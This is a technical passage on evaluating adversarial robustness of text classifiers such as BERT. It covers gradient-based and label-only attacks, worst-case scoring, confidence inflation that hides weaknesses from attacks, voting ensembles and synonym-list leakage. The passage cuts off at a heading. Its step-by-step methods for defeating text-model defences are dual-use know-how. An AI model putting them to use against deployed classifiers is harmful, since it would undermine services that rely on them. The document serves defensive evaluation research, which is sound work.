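Gradient-based attacks are standard for image classifiers, where an attacker can make every pixel slightly brighter or darker. Text is harder to attack this way because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) works around this by adjusting the probabilities of edits instead of the words themselves.

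TextGrad first passes the text through a masked language model such as BERT and collects a list of likely replacements for each position. (The positions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads.) The attack then has two kinds of choice to make: which positions to change, and which candidate to put in each. In the final text, each choice is a plain yes or no. During the search, TextGrad gives each choice a number between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. At every step, it does the following:

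1. It draws 20 concrete versions of the text according to the current probabilities.
2. It calculates the loss and its gradient for each version and averages the gradients.
3. It moves the probabilities in the direction that reduces the loss, then adjusts them to respect the limit on the number of changes.

The loss has two parts. The first is the original label's raw score minus the highest raw score of any other label, or zero if that difference is negative. The second penalises replacements that make the text less fluent. Once the first part reaches zero, the attack has succeeded, and further search can improve fluency. TextGrad can therefore choose positions and replacements jointly and revise earlier choices, whereas a greedy search fixes one word at a time.

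Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy attack with the same candidate words, to measure how much the search contributes. The table gives attack success rates against standard BERT classifiers, with changes limited to 25% of the text.

| Dataset | Greedy search | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| MNLI (inference) | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| RTE (inference) | 60.7% | 71.9% |
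| QNLI (questions and answers) | 68.0% | 70.5% |
| AG News | 60.4% | 74.5% |

The difference ranges from about 3 to 14 points, so a defence that looks robust to greedy attacks may score well partly because their search is limited. Gradient access alone does not make an attack strong. HotFlip also uses gradients but succeeded on only 56.1% of the SST-2 texts. GBDA, another gradient-based attack, had a success rate of 85.7% against standard BERT but only 27.7% against BERT trained with ASCC. TextGrad's success rate against the same ASCC model was 92.0%, so an evaluator who ran only GBDA would have greatly overestimated ASCC's robustness.

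TextGrad also shows how much a defence's score can depend on its training attack. BERT trained on TextFooler's examples kept an accuracy of 49.7% under TextFooler but only 16.0% under TextGrad. BERT trained on TextGrad's examples kept 50.6% under TextGrad and 33.9% under TextFooler. The TextGrad-trained model also did better under two attacks that neither model was trained on, scoring 27.6% against 20.8% under BERT-Attack and 41.1% against 19.8% under BAE. But both attacks take their replacements from a masked language model, as TextGrad does, so they partly resemble the attack that model was trained on. The TextGrad-trained model was also less accurate on unmodified texts, at 80.4% compared with 88.2%.

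An evaluator comparing defences usually wants to know whether harmful edits exist within the rules, and can search for them with gradient-based attacks such as TextGrad, which use the model's parameters. An edit found this way works just as well for an attacker who finds it another way. *Learning to Attack* points out that real attackers rarely have the parameters, which matters when the aim is to predict how often a particular attacker will succeed.

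### Average or worst case

After running several attacks, an evaluator has to combine the results. Wang and Lin average the performance drop rate over their two attacks, and Hou and colleagues average accuracy under attack over five tests, including the attacks that some of their defences trained on. An average gives the expected result against an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random, but many real attackers can try them all and use whichever works. Worst-case scoring allows for this by counting a text as correct only if it survives every attack.

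On AG News, FreeLB++ averages 49.7% over the three attacks and RanMASK averages 44.1%, but that lead depends partly on the choice of attacks. TextFooler and TextBugger are very similar. If the two together count as much as BERT-Attack, the averages become 47.8% and 45.5%, and the lead shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.3. Worst-case scoring avoids this problem because a near-duplicate attack breaks few additional texts and can never raise the score.

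The worst-case scores themselves are unknown, because Li and colleagues report totals for each attack and not which texts survived. If all the attacks faced the same texts, the totals set only these bounds for k attacks:

max(0, sum of the k accuracies − 100 × (k − 1)) ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ lowest of the k accuracies

Against all three attacks together, FreeLB++ could score at most 41.8%, its accuracy under BERT-Attack. It could also score zero, because the attacks left it wrong on 48.5%, 44.1% and 58.2% of the texts, which adds up to more than 100%, so together they could have broken every text. RanMASK could score anywhere from zero to 37.9%. If surviving one attack had no bearing on surviving another, the scores would be about 12% for FreeLB++ and 8% for RanMASK. Some texts are probably easy to attack by any method, which would make both scores higher. RanMASK would score higher than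 FreeLB++ if the attacks broke mostly the same texts against RanMASK but different ones against FreeLB++. This is possible given the published averages.

Total accuracy under each attack is sometimes enough to show which defence has the higher worst-case score. In Wang and Lin's results for DeBERTa on SST2, their version of temperature training has an accuracy of 56.1% under TextFooler and 66.2% under TextBugger, so the model must have classified at least 22.3% of the texts correctly under both attacks. FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3%, so its worst-case score cannot be higher than that. Temperature training therefore scores higher on this pair of attacks, whether by average or worst case. With three attacks, totals guarantee a worst-case score above zero only if the average accuracy exceeds 66.7%, which no defence in Li and colleagues' benchmark achieves. Publishing the outcome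 for each text would remove the uncertainty without extra queries.

Image classification has used worst-case scoring for years. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two follow gradients of different loss functions, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack uses random search guided only by the model's output scores. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

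In some of their results, averaging would have ranked the wrong defence first. The table compares two defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the same limit on how far each pixel may change.

| Defence | First gradient attack | Second gradient attack | FAB | Square Attack | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
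| Zhang and Xu | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 36.5% |

Zhang and Xu's defence leads by seven points on average across the four attacks but trails by more than seven in the worst case. Two of the attacks mostly failed against it, which raised its average, but an attacker could have used one of the others. The worst-case score is slightly lower than the score under any single attack, because the attacks don't all break the same images.

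Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that RobustBench, a leading ranking of image defences, still relies on AutoAttack, although a fixed set of attacks does not show how much a better set would find. They start from a large pool of attacks and repeatedly add the attack, or the extra queries for an attack already chosen, that brings the largest improvement per query. They then test the resulting sets on defences not used in the selection. A text benchmark could apply the same principle by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most texts that have survived so far.

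Worst-case scoring is riskier for text than for images. Keeping pixel changes small nearly always preserves an image's correct label, but text attacks can produce invalid edits, and worst-case scoring counts those from every attack in the set against the defence. Adding BAE, whose edits often obscure the correct label, could therefore lower every defence's score without revealing a real weakness. All the attacks in a set need the same validity rules, and human readers should check a sample of the texts on which only one attack succeeds.

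When a defence makes random choices, each additional attempt gives it another chance to err by chance, even if the edit has no effect. *DecisionRobust* controls for this by sending identical requests repeatedly. Some decisions changed, but on every source of examples the repeated requests caused fewer failures than the combined attacks. The same control would suit RanMASK and SAFER.

### Ageing attack libraries

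Most evaluators use whatever attacks their software provides. Wang and Lin say this is why they rely on TextFooler and TextBugger, both introduced before 2020. According to them, the TextAttack library includes only attacks from before 2021, and the OpenAttack library only those up to 2020. Old attacks make new results easier to compare with earlier ones, but researchers have had years to design defences with them in mind. A benchmark built only from these libraries also leaves out TextGrad and Charmer.

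An attack's default settings can change while its name stays the same. According to TextAttack's documentation, its version of BERT-Attack now considers 8 candidate replacements per word by default, down from 48 in the original paper, to keep the running time manageable. Having fewer candidates weakens the attack, so a defence tested with the new default could appear more robust than one tested with the original setting, though both papers would report "accuracy under BERT-Attack". Papers need to give the library version and any settings that affect the attack's strength.

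Much of the work on attacks from 2025 and 2026 concerns attackers who have less access to the victim model or can send it fewer queries. *PivotAttack* (2026), *LBA* (2026) and *OASIS* (2026) describe label-only attacks, and LBA is designed to work with few queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) develops a transfer attack, which prepares the altered text on other models and then uses it on the victim. *Q-FAKER* (2025) needs no queries to the victim. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to evolutionary search, an older approach that GeneticAttack also uses.

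*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDOA, an attack on models whose labels vary in wording or number, which older attacks cannot handle. For example, a large language model asked to choose between "joy" and "sadness" may reply "happy", and some classifiers give a text several labels at once. TDOA collects the victim model's labels for 50 texts and groups the texts and labels by meaning. It trains a small substitute model to predict the groups, then edits each text to push the substitute towards the group furthest from the text's meaning. The attacker then queries the victim once per text, using only the finished version. TDOA succeeded on more than 40% of texts against several large language models, including some from OpenAI's GPT family.

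This success rate is much lower than TextFooler's against an undefended BERT, but TDOA uses far less information. In a comparison of defences, such an attack is most useful as the label-only or few-query option in a varied set that also includes stronger attacks.

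## Attacks that fail although the model is still vulnerable

An attack can fail because no permitted edit changes the predicted label, or because its search missed the edits that do. Accuracy under attack counts both as successes for the defence. This becomes a serious problem when a defence interferes with the search. TextFooler and similar attacks use the model's confidence scores to choose edits. If those scores stop responding to edits, the search is reduced to guessing, and accuracy under attack rises even though the model still makes all the errors it made before.

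### How temperature hides useful edits

At temperature T, a classifier gives class c this probability:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ_i exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the raw score of class c, the sum runs over all classes, and T is normally 1. Dividing every score by a positive T keeps them in the same order, so the predicted class never changes, and a text that causes a misclassification at one temperature does so at all of them.

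The confidence does change, however. With two classes, it depends only on the gap d between the two raw scores:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose TextFooler ranks two words by deletion. Deleting word A narrows the gap from 4 to 3, while deleting word B narrows it only to 3.9.

| Text | Gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Without word A | 3.0 | 95.3% | 100% |
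| Without word B | 3.9 | 98.0% | 100% |

At the normal temperature, word A is clearly the better target. At a temperature of 0.1, the three probabilities differ by less than one part in ten trillion. Neural networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so all three probabilities round to exactly 1 and both words have an importance of zero. The same rounding hides the effect of replacing words, so no replacement the attack tries appears to lower the confidence.

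A very high temperature pushes every probability towards 50%, which also shrinks the differences between edits towards the smallest difference the computer can store.

With two classes, changing the temperature alters TextFooler's word ranking only through rounding. A wider gap between the two logits always means higher confidence, so exact arithmetic would keep the words in the same order at any temperature. With three or more classes, the temperature can also change which of two edits looks better, because it alters how much the less likely classes affect the confidence score.

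### A threefold gain with no change in predictions

Raina and colleagues tested this on their standard DeBERTa classifier for film-review sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, which other papers call MR. They lowered the trained model's temperature, which raised its average confidence on unmodified texts from 97.1% to 99.98%. They then repeated their four attacks, all with the TextAttack library's default settings.

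Raina and colleagues also tested DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from image classification. It finds several harmful shifts of the word vectors for each text and combines their gradients to choose the next training step. The resulting model's average confidence was 99.97%, although nobody intended to make it overconfident. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after calibration, in which the attacker corrects the temperature before searching.

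| Classifier | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% | 31.4% |
| Inflated confidence | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 37.7% |
| Inflated confidence, calibrated | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 31.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| DDi-AT, calibrated | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 31.8% |

The model with inflated confidence makes the same predictions as the standard one, so every text that fooled the standard model would fool it too. Its true robustness to TextFooler's edits is therefore no higher than 17.8%, and the extra 36.5 points come entirely from the attack searching less effectively. DDi-AT's predictions differ from the standard model's, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but calibration removed nearly all of its apparent gain as well.

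The attacks no longer ranked words correctly by importance. Raina and colleagues compared each attack's word rankings for the standard model and its overconfident copy, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. Jin and colleagues' test with randomly picked words showed that TextFooler is much weaker without a good ranking.

Using more attacks wouldn't have exposed the problem, since accuracy rose under all four. The rise was much smaller under BAE, so testing only with BAE would have shown little of the effect. The size of the rise also depends on the dataset: inflating a standard model's confidence raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, but from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets sorted into six emotions.

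### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues traced DDi-AT's overconfidence to the way it rescales gradients. The method rescales the gradient to a fixed length at each training step, whereas standard practice is to shorten only unusually long gradients. When they switched DDi-AT to the standard practice, its average confidence fell to 97.2%, about the same as for ordinary training.

This probably happens because gradients normally shrink as a model fits its training data, which slows training. When gradients have a fixed length, every step stays large and keeps pushing the raw scores apart.

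The same setting had the same effect on other methods. With fixed-length gradients, a model with no defence scored 47.2% under TextFooler, and calibration reduced this to 18.8%. PGD fell from 58.0% to 17.7%, and ASCC from 54.3% to 15.1%. Without that setting, PGD scored 19.9% both before and after calibration. A difference in training code unrelated to the defence could therefore change which defence scores highest.

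It can also mislead developers when they tune a defence. DDi-AT searches for harmful shifts in several small steps, and Raina and colleagues tried three, five and seven. Accuracy under PWWS was 61.1%, 55.5% and 40.1% respectively, which makes three steps look best. After calibration the figures were 23.1%, 31.1% and 31.2%, so three steps was actually the worst choice. (DDi-AT's results at some of these settings also vary widely between seeds.)

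### Two checks on the temperature

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The simpler of Raina and colleagues' two checks restores this as far as one number can:

1. Take a set of labelled texts that played no part in training, and record the model's raw scores for each.
2. Find the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall. Formally, this minimises −Σ log P(y_i | x_i; T), where y_i is the correct label of text x_i.
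3. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
4. Submit the altered texts to the original model and count its errors.

The last step scores the attack on the model as its developer built it, so the attacker has not tampered with the defence. The rescaled copy only guides the search. Adjusting the temperature suits this purpose because it never changes the predicted class, so any text that fools the copy also fools the original. Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a calibration method with more adjustable numbers, and found it far less stable. After Platt scaling, the overconfident model still scored 34.6% on average under TextFooler, with large differences between runs.

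In their second check, they search directly for the most damaging temperature, the one that minimises accuracy under attack, Q(T). Each value of Q requires a complete attack on the held-out texts, so this check is much slower. But Q has roughly the shape of a single valley, so a standard search method needs only a few tries. The team searched with DeepWordBug alone and then used the resulting temperature for all four attacks.

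The slower check, direct search, is sometimes necessary. When Raina and colleagues raised the temperature of the standard model until its average confidence was 50.00007%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary calibration only reduced this to 31.5%, whereas direct search reduced it to 22.0%. The calibration optimiser never found a suitable temperature, and average confidence was still almost exactly 50% afterwards. An evaluator should therefore report the model's average confidence before and after calibration. If it is still close to 100%, or to an even split between the classes, calibration hasn't worked.

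Raina and colleagues recommend running at least the simple check in every robustness evaluation. It takes little effort and does not penalise defences that lack this kind of hidden problem. When the team trained augmentation, PGD, FreeLB and ASCC without fixed-length gradients, the check barely changed their scores.

A transfer attack is a poor substitute for these checks. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had prepared against the standard model. This is only four points below its accuracy under direct attack and far above the 18.4% found with calibration.

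### Averaging scores or counting votes

Randomised ensembles such as SAFER and RanMASK can hide the same information, depending on how they combine the outputs for the altered copies of an input. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, distinguishes two methods. A logits-summed ensemble adds up the raw scores for each class, which amounts to averaging them. A majority-vote ensemble counts how many members choose each class and outputs only the winner.

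Suppose an ensemble has 100 copies, each with a gap of 4 between the raw scores for the correct class and the other one. If the ensemble averages raw scores, an edit that narrows every gap to 2 lowers its confidence from 98% to 88%. If it counts votes, the result stays 100 to 0, so the attacker can't see that the edit has brought the model halfway to an error.

Li and colleagues used averaged scores in their main benchmark. In a separate experiment on AG News, they compared averaged scores with majority votes, treating each class's share of the votes as its probability. The percentage after RanMASK's name is the share of words hidden in each copy.

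| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

With averaged scores, SAFER tied for fifth in accuracy under TextFooler among the eleven defences in the benchmark. With votes, it would have ranked first, 27 points ahead of FreeLB++. Accuracy on unmodified texts was the same with either method.

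Voting helped most where the copies differed least. SAFER swaps some words for synonyms and the lighter version of RanMASK hides one word in twenty, so the vote is nearly unanimous. TextFooler skips a word if no replacement lowers the confidence, which happens constantly when the vote is nearly unanimous. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the copies disagree more often, so the attacker can use changes in the vote shares to choose replacements.

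The case against voting is slightly weaker than the case against inflated confidence. Changing the temperature provably does not change any prediction, but voting and averaging can pick different classes, so some of the gain from voting could be real. An evaluator could test this by attacking the version with averaged scores and submitting the successful texts to the voting version. Li and colleagues thought the comparison might be unfair because the field lacked effective attacks on voting ensembles. They advised researchers to use averaged scores when they want to prove that a defence works, but accepted that voting may be useful in practice.

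*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents RSMI, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and hides words that strongly influence the prediction. Moon, Joty and colleagues designed RSMI to decide by majority vote, but used averaged scores in the main evaluation to avoid giving a false impression of its robustness. An appendix gives the results with voting, which were 8.5 to 22.4 points higher under TextFooler, depending on the dataset and the underlying model.

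### When randomness confuses the search

A defence that makes random choices can disrupt an attack even if the model reveals its confidence scores. If the defence hides different words each time it receives a text, the score for the same text changes from one query to the next. The attacker cannot tell whether a score fell because of an edit or because the defence happened to hide an important word.

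Moon and colleagues tested how much of random masking's robustness comes from this confusion by varying the number of masked copies whose scores the model averages for each query. Using more copies should strengthen the defence if the ensemble protects the model, but weaken it if the noise does, because averaging cancels the noise. The table gives attack success rates.

| Words hidden per copy | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
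|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

The attack improved with each increase in the number of copies. Moon and colleagues concluded that random masking mostly obstructs the attack without making the model more robust. An attacker can cancel the noise in the same way, by sending each text several times and averaging the replies, if the query limit allows it.

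Which defence looks better also depends on the number of copies. Moon and colleagues compared random masking with a version that uses gradients to choose which words to hide, and so always hides the same ones. With five hidden words, the attack success rate against the gradient version was 80.7%. Random masking looks more robust than this version when the attack uses one copy, with a success rate of 68.4%, but much less robust when it uses fifty, with a rate of 96.3%.

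### Fitting the attack to the defence

Rescaling the confidence, replacing votes with averaged scores and repeating noisy queries are all steps towards an adaptive attack, which is one adjusted to the defence being tested. Such adjustments conflict with the idea that a standard benchmark should treat every defence alike. However, running identical attack software on every defence treats them alike only in a narrow sense, because it favours any defence that happens to disable that software. It is fairer to test each defence with an attack that can use that defence's output, under the same limits on edits and queries.

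Research on larger language models supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) broke 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had usually reported rates near zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

### Attackers who see only labels

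A developer might reply that none of this matters in practice because the attacker will never see the raw scores. *LBA* states that most real-world services return no confidence scores. If so, a defence that defeats score-based attacks has defeated the attacks that people could otherwise use. Moon and colleagues similarly defend majority voting as a practical measure against attacks that need probabilities.

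*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that deliberately misleads attackers by multiplying the model's raw scores by random amounts, which distorts the confidence values but leaves the predicted label unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this does not stop attacks that use only the label. This is a fair way to present the method because it specifies which attackers the method obstructs and doesn't suggest that the model makes fewer errors.

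The reply holds if the service withholds or distorts its scores and the attacker has no copy of the model to practise on. Even then, it does not justify ranking one defence above another. Any classifier can withhold its scores, including one with no defence, so the protection doesn't come from the defence being tested. If the attacker sees only labels, the evaluator should hide every model's scores and run an attack that needs only labels.

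*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that uses only the model's predicted label. It starts from an altered text that the model already gets wrong, then moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Finally, it recombines a population of candidate texts to make the result as similar to the original as possible. With the same random choices, this attack would get identical results against Raina and colleagues' standard model and the overconfident copy.

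*Q-FAKER* assumes that the attacker sees no output, not even labels, does not know the training data and has one attempt per text. The attacker therefore prepares the text on a substitute model trained on different data. Hiding the scores makes no difference to this attacker either. But the poor results of Raina and colleagues' transfer test suggest that such attacks can miss many of a model's errors. They are therefore better for estimating the risk from a particular outsider than for measuring a model's robustness.

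### The doubt about high-temperature training

These findings cast doubt on the largest gains in Wang and Lin's benchmark. With BERT as the underlying model, training at a temperature of 10 raised accuracy on SST2 under the TextFooler attack from 6.6% to 41.6%. Excluding Wang and Lin's own version of temperature training, the next best method was a variant of label smoothing, which reached 15.5%. Their paper describes default attacks and does not mention calibrating the finished models.

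Training at a high temperature is likely to produce the overconfidence that calibration is meant to correct. To be 98% confident, a two-class model needs a gap of about 4 between its raw scores at a normal temperature but about 40 at a temperature of 10, so training at 10 pushes the scores much further apart. If the trained model then runs at the normal temperature, a gap of 40 gives a confidence that rounds to exactly 1. Raina and colleagues found a much wider spread of raw scores after training at a temperature of 100.

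Raina and colleagues proposed high-temperature training as a defence, and they report its results after calibration for this reason. In their appendix, a DeBERTa model trained at a temperature of 200 scored 56.6% under TextFooler without calibration and 26.8% with it. Calibration removed most of the apparent robustness, but the model still scored eight points higher than one trained at the normal temperature, which scored 18.8% with calibration.

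| Experiment | Training temperature | Calibrated before attack | Normal training | High-temperature training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin, BERT, SST2 | 10 | none described | 6.6% | 41.6% | 35.0 |
| Wang and Lin, BERT, MR | 10 | none described | 3.9% | 35.3% | 31.3 |
| Raina and colleagues, BERT, MR | 10 | yes | 21.0% | 25.9% | 4.9 |
| Raina and colleagues, DeBERTa, MR | 200 | yes | 18.8% | 26.8% | 8.0 |

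The two middle rows are the closest match, with the same dataset, underlying model, training temperature and attack. The gain is more than six times as large in the experiment that describes no calibration. This would be expected if most of that gain came from a disrupted search, but it doesn't prove that it did. The models with normal training also differ by 17 points, although both teams used TextAttack's default settings and accuracy on unmodified texts is nearly the same. Something else in the training or the attack must differ, and it might also affect the gain.

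The 56.6% result is also imperfect evidence about Wang and Lin's models. Raina and colleagues trained their high-temperature models with fixed-length gradients, which cause overconfidence on their own, and Wang and Lin don't mention using them. The appendix shows that a high-temperature model can look twice as robust as it is, but not how much of the difference is due to the temperature.

The calibrated results suggest that high-temperature training offers some protection, though less reliably than the benchmark implies. Raina and colleagues found that training on the full AG News training set at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training data, the same temperature raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They suggest that high-temperature training helps by moving texts further from the boundary between classes, but leave a rigorous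 explanation to future work. A wider gap in raw scores can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the effect of every edit by ten.

The size of the real gain could change how the defences rank. If high-temperature training added five to eight points to undefended BERT's 6.6% on SST2, it would score between about 12% and 15%, below the label-smoothing variant's 15.5%. This is only an illustration, since the five-to-eight-point gains were measured on another dataset and, in one case, with another underlying model. Wang and Lin have released their code, so anyone with the computing time could retrain the models, calibrate all of them and run TextFooler again.

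## What the defender may know and spend

A benchmark that holds every attack to the same limits can still favour some defences, because defenders differ in what they know and how much computation they use. One may know in advance which word substitutions the attacker will use, while another may run the classifier a hundred times for every text. Either advantage can raise accuracy under attack, so a comparison has to give it to every defence or report which defences had it.

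### Training on the attacker's synonyms

SAFER, DNE and ASCC all need a synonym set before training begins. TextFooler also takes its replacements from a fixed source, "counter-fitted" word vectors, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. If the defender builds its synonym set from the same vectors, the classifier is trained on the attacker's replacements, and the test partly repeats the training material. Much the same happens when the defender augments its training data with examples from a known attack.

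Li and colleagues measured this advantage on AG News by training each defence with the attacker's set and with a separate one.

| Defence | TextFooler, shared set | TextFooler, separate set | TextBugger, shared set | TextBugger, separate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Under TextFooler, sharing the set adds 11 to 16 points, enough to change the benchmark's rankings. With separate sets, SAFER tied for fifth among the eleven defences, DNE came ninth and ASCC tenth. With the shared set they would have come second, third and fourth.

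For the main benchmark, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the counter-fitted vectors and built the defender's synonym set from GloVe, a standard collection of word vectors without that adjustment. The two sets still overlap heavily. Of the words in the defender's set, 69.7% were in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words the attacker's set covered 73% of the defender's synonyms. If all words have similar numbers of synonyms, about half of the defender's synonym pairs (0.697 × 0.73 = 51%) were also available to the attacker. Li and colleagues don't report the share of the attacker's pairs that the defender had trained on, which would be more useful.

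The separate set may also be worse. Unadjusted vectors often place antonyms close together, so part of the 11 to 16 points could come from training on bad synonyms rather than from losing inside knowledge. Repeating the experiment with a second carefully made list, such as one from WordNet, would help separate the two causes.

### Why a guarantee needs a list

A certified defence's guarantee covers only a defined set of edits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) list the allowed substitutes for each word and consider every combination. The median IMDB review has 10^31 combinations, far too many to test one by one. They instead use interval bound propagation, which encloses the vectors of a word and its substitutes in a box and bounds the network's output for every point inside. A word missing from the list may lie outside the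 box, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

SAFER needs a list for a different reason. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a set of up to 100 related words, from which the defence picks random replacements. A word and its synonym have largely the same set, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the mix of random copies. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its permitted synonyms, as a share of the set. If the attacker can change R words, the share of copies voting for any class can move by at most

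Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R

The prediction is certified if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than 2Q. Suppose the attacker can change two words, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95. Q is then 0.145 and the lead must exceed 0.29, so a vote of 80% to 20% is certified but one of 60% to 40% is not. If the attacker uses a word from outside the list, the overlap may be zero, which raises Q to 1 and removes the guarantee.

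Ye and colleagues used SAFER with BERT to certify 87.35% of their IMDB test reviews, so no attack limited to their synonym list can push accuracy below that level. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAFER's accuracy was only 39.5% under TextFooler, which used a different list. The different lists may not explain the whole gap, because the two teams also trained their models differently, and Li and colleagues averaged the model's scores, whereas the guarantee applies to votes.

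RanMASK can certify predictions without a synonym list. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies random masking to models that rank documents, explains that if the defence hides enough words and the attacker has changed only a few, most masked copies are unlikely to show all the changes. With 90% of a 44-word news item hidden, about four words remain visible in each copy. A single changed word appears in 9% of the copies, but if the attacker changes 13 words, the most that Li and colleagues allow, at least one appears in 77%. The guarantee therefore holds whichever words the attacker substitutes, but only up to a limited number of changes.

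Guarantees also reduce accuracy or limit the choice of model. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds become too loose to use with a network as deep as BERT, and SAFER gains some robustness only when its clean accuracy falls from 96% to 82%.

### Should the defender know the list?

Li and colleagues argue that giving defenders the attacker's synonyms is unrealistic, because nobody can restrict which synonyms a real attacker uses. They recommend that future papers report results for defences without access to the attacker's synonym set. Wang and Lin agree and test only defences that need no synonym set. This treats the tested defences equally, but it leaves SAFER, DNE and ASCC out of the comparison.

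The case for a known list is that it can describe what a classifier should ignore, whoever the attacker is. Jia and colleagues based their substitutes on an earlier attack's rules because human judges had found that its edits kept the original label. Robustness is hard to achieve even when the list is known. Under attacks restricted to these substitutes, accuracy on IMDB was 8% with normal training, 35% with augmentation and 75% with certified training. The counter-fitted vectors are also public, so a benchmark that withholds them gives its defender less information than a real defender could have.

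Both tests are useful because they measure different abilities. Letting the defender and attacker share a list of word swaps tests whether a defence can learn to ignore known swaps, while giving them separate lists tests how well that ability carries over to swaps outside the defender's list. A paper can report both results, but should rank defences by the second if real attackers can choose their words freely. If it allows a shared list, every defence should be able to use it. Augmentation, for example, could add training texts with random swaps from that list.

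### Training time

Wang and Lin measured how long RoBERTa takes to train with each defence, relative to normal training. PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps, took 6.3 times as long on SST2 and 10.2 times as long on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs. The regularisation methods took 1.0 to 1.3 times as long. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes another method designed to use little compute. It adds a small module to the network and needs only standard training, with no attacked texts.

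A plot of accuracy under attack against running time shows whether a defence's extra time makes the model more accurate. These are the coordinates for RoBERTa under TextFooler on SST2 and on SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations.

| Defence | Training time, SST2 | Accuracy under attack, SST2 | Training time, SIQA | Accuracy under attack, SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 58.0% |
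| PGD | 6.3 | 8.8% | 4.1 | 58.4% |
| TA-VAT | 4.2 | 9.2% | 2.6 | 62.3% |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 6.4% | 2.2 | 59.0% |
| Flooding-X | 1.2 | 5.4% | 1.1 | 58.0% |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 11.6% | 1.1 | 59.8% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 1.2 | 23.5% | 1.1 | 59.8% |
| Temperature of 10 | 1.1 | 45.6% | 1.0 | 59.2% |
| Wang and Lin's temperature training | 1.1 | 48.9% | 1.1 | 63.0% |

The plot shows resource use on the horizontal axis and accuracy under attack on the vertical axis. A logarithmic scale for resource use keeps the methods that use the least from crowding together. A defence drops out if another is more accurate under attack without using more resources. The remaining defences form the frontier and are the only ones worth considering on these two measures.

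On SST2, this leaves just the undefended model and Wang and Lin's temperature training. The temperature results may be largely due to a disrupted search, so the frontier is also worth drawing without them. It then consists of the undefended model and the two kinds of label smoothing, which still excludes PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT. On SIQA without the temperature methods, TA-VAT stays on the frontier because it scores 2.5 points more than label smoothing, though it takes more than twice as long to train.

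Li and colleagues don't report training times. This matters most for FreeLB++, which did best against TextFooler on AG News, where they trained it with 30 inner steps per update. Wang and Lin used five steps for FreeLB, which took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as normal training. If the extra time grows in proportion to the number of steps, FreeLB++ would take roughly 8 to 14 times as long as normal training. That may be worthwhile, but readers need the training times to judge.

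### The cost of every prediction

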